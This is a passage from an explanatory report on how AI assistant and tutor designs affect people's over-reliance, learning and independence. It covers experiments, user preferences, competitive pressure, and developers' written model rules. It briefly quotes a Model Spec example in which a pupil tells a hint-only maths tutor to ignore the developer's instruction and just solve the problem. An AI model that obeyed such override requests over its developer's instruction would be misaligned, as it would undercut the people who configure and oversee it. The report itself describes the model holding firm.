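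People in these last three groups followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. Explanations alone were less effective, perhaps because people assumed that an answer with an explanation was good. But even with the extra steps, people still relied on the AI too much, and the steps helped most among people who already enjoyed hard thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people were also better at rejecting a chatbot's errors, so the design helped least among the people more likely to accept those errors.

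Making people commit to a view before they see the AI's answer can also lead them to rely on the AI too little. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They apparently became attached to the view they had stated. Someone who overrules a good machine too often does worse than someone who accepts all its answers, as the worked example about checking showed, so this design suits work in which the machine is often wrong.

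It may not teach people much, either. In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina ran three experiments with similar questions about food, and tested what people had learned:

| What people saw | Better decisions with AI? | Did they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation, before they chose | Yes | No |
| A recommendation and an explanation, after a first choice | Yes | No |
| An explanation only, with no recommendation | Yes | Yes |

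People learned only when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. Presumably, those who were given a recommendation could use it without working through the reasons. This finding is more useful than the 2021 result for anyone worried about enfeeblement, because a person who avoids a mistake but learns nothing will need the same help next time. But the learning concerned simple facts about nutrition, and a short experiment can't show how long it lasts.

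An AI can also ask questions. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements followed logically from the reasons given for them. People did better when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong.

AI tutors can also hold back answers throughout a lesson. The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey neither harmed nor measurably helped pupils. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested a tutor that took 194 Harvard physics students through problems one step at a time. The students learned about twice as much as in a well-taught class on the same material, in less time. The researchers wrote out correct solutions for the tutor in advance, which made it less likely to mislead students. The trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university, and because it compared the tutor with a class, it can't show how much of the gain came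 from holding back answers.

### People like the demanding version less

In three studies, people noticed the effort a method required but not its benefit. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that best stopped them from following bad advice. Fogliato's radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to commit to an answer first. In a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, which did not involve AI, physics students who solved problems in class learned more than students who listened to a polished lecture, but felt that they had learned less.

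The Harvard students who used the AI tutor are an exception, since they said they felt more engaged than in class. Such a tutor adds work, but it also removes some annoyances by answering immediately and letting students set the pace. People may therefore accept a demanding design if it is better in other ways, and a company that wants to sell one has to find out what those ways are.

Competition can work against chatbots designed to make users think for themselves. If one chatbot asks a user what she thinks and another answers her question, she can switch to the second in a few seconds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced learning modes in 2025 that ask questions and give hints, but pupils can turn ChatGPT's off at any time. "Pacing the Frontier" describes the same competitive pressure.

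### What developers' rules say about independence

AI companies also write down how their models should treat users. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if she would approve of it after reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just supply it. If she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should help her do that. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be careful about promoting its own opinions, because it talks to so many people that even a slight influence on each of them could affect a whole society.

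The test is sensible for one person at a time, but it can miss a harm that builds up across many people. Each programmer in a firm might reasonably approve of letting Claude write her code. If they all do, the firm may end up with nobody who can tell whether the code is right. This is the tragedy of the commons that Russell described, and an assistant that considers only its current user's wishes cannot prevent it.

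OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids its models to manipulate users or pursue a hidden agenda. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the real world, which tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. The section is about loneliness more than lost skill. The clearest protection for learning is in an example about following instructions, in which a developer has built a mathematics tutor and told the model not to give full solutions. If a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instruction outranks the pupil's.

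Neither document shows how the models behave. The *HumanAgencyBench* tests, on which Claude models had mixed results, came before the constitution, so someone would have to repeat them on newer models to find out whether the constitution has made a difference. Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would give the answer to most people who asked for it.

A school can choose an AI tutor that withholds answers, and its pupils can't overrule the choice, at least on the school's computers. An employer could do the same for trainees if it were willing to wait longer for their work. An adult at home has to impose the rule on herself, usually when she most wants the answer.
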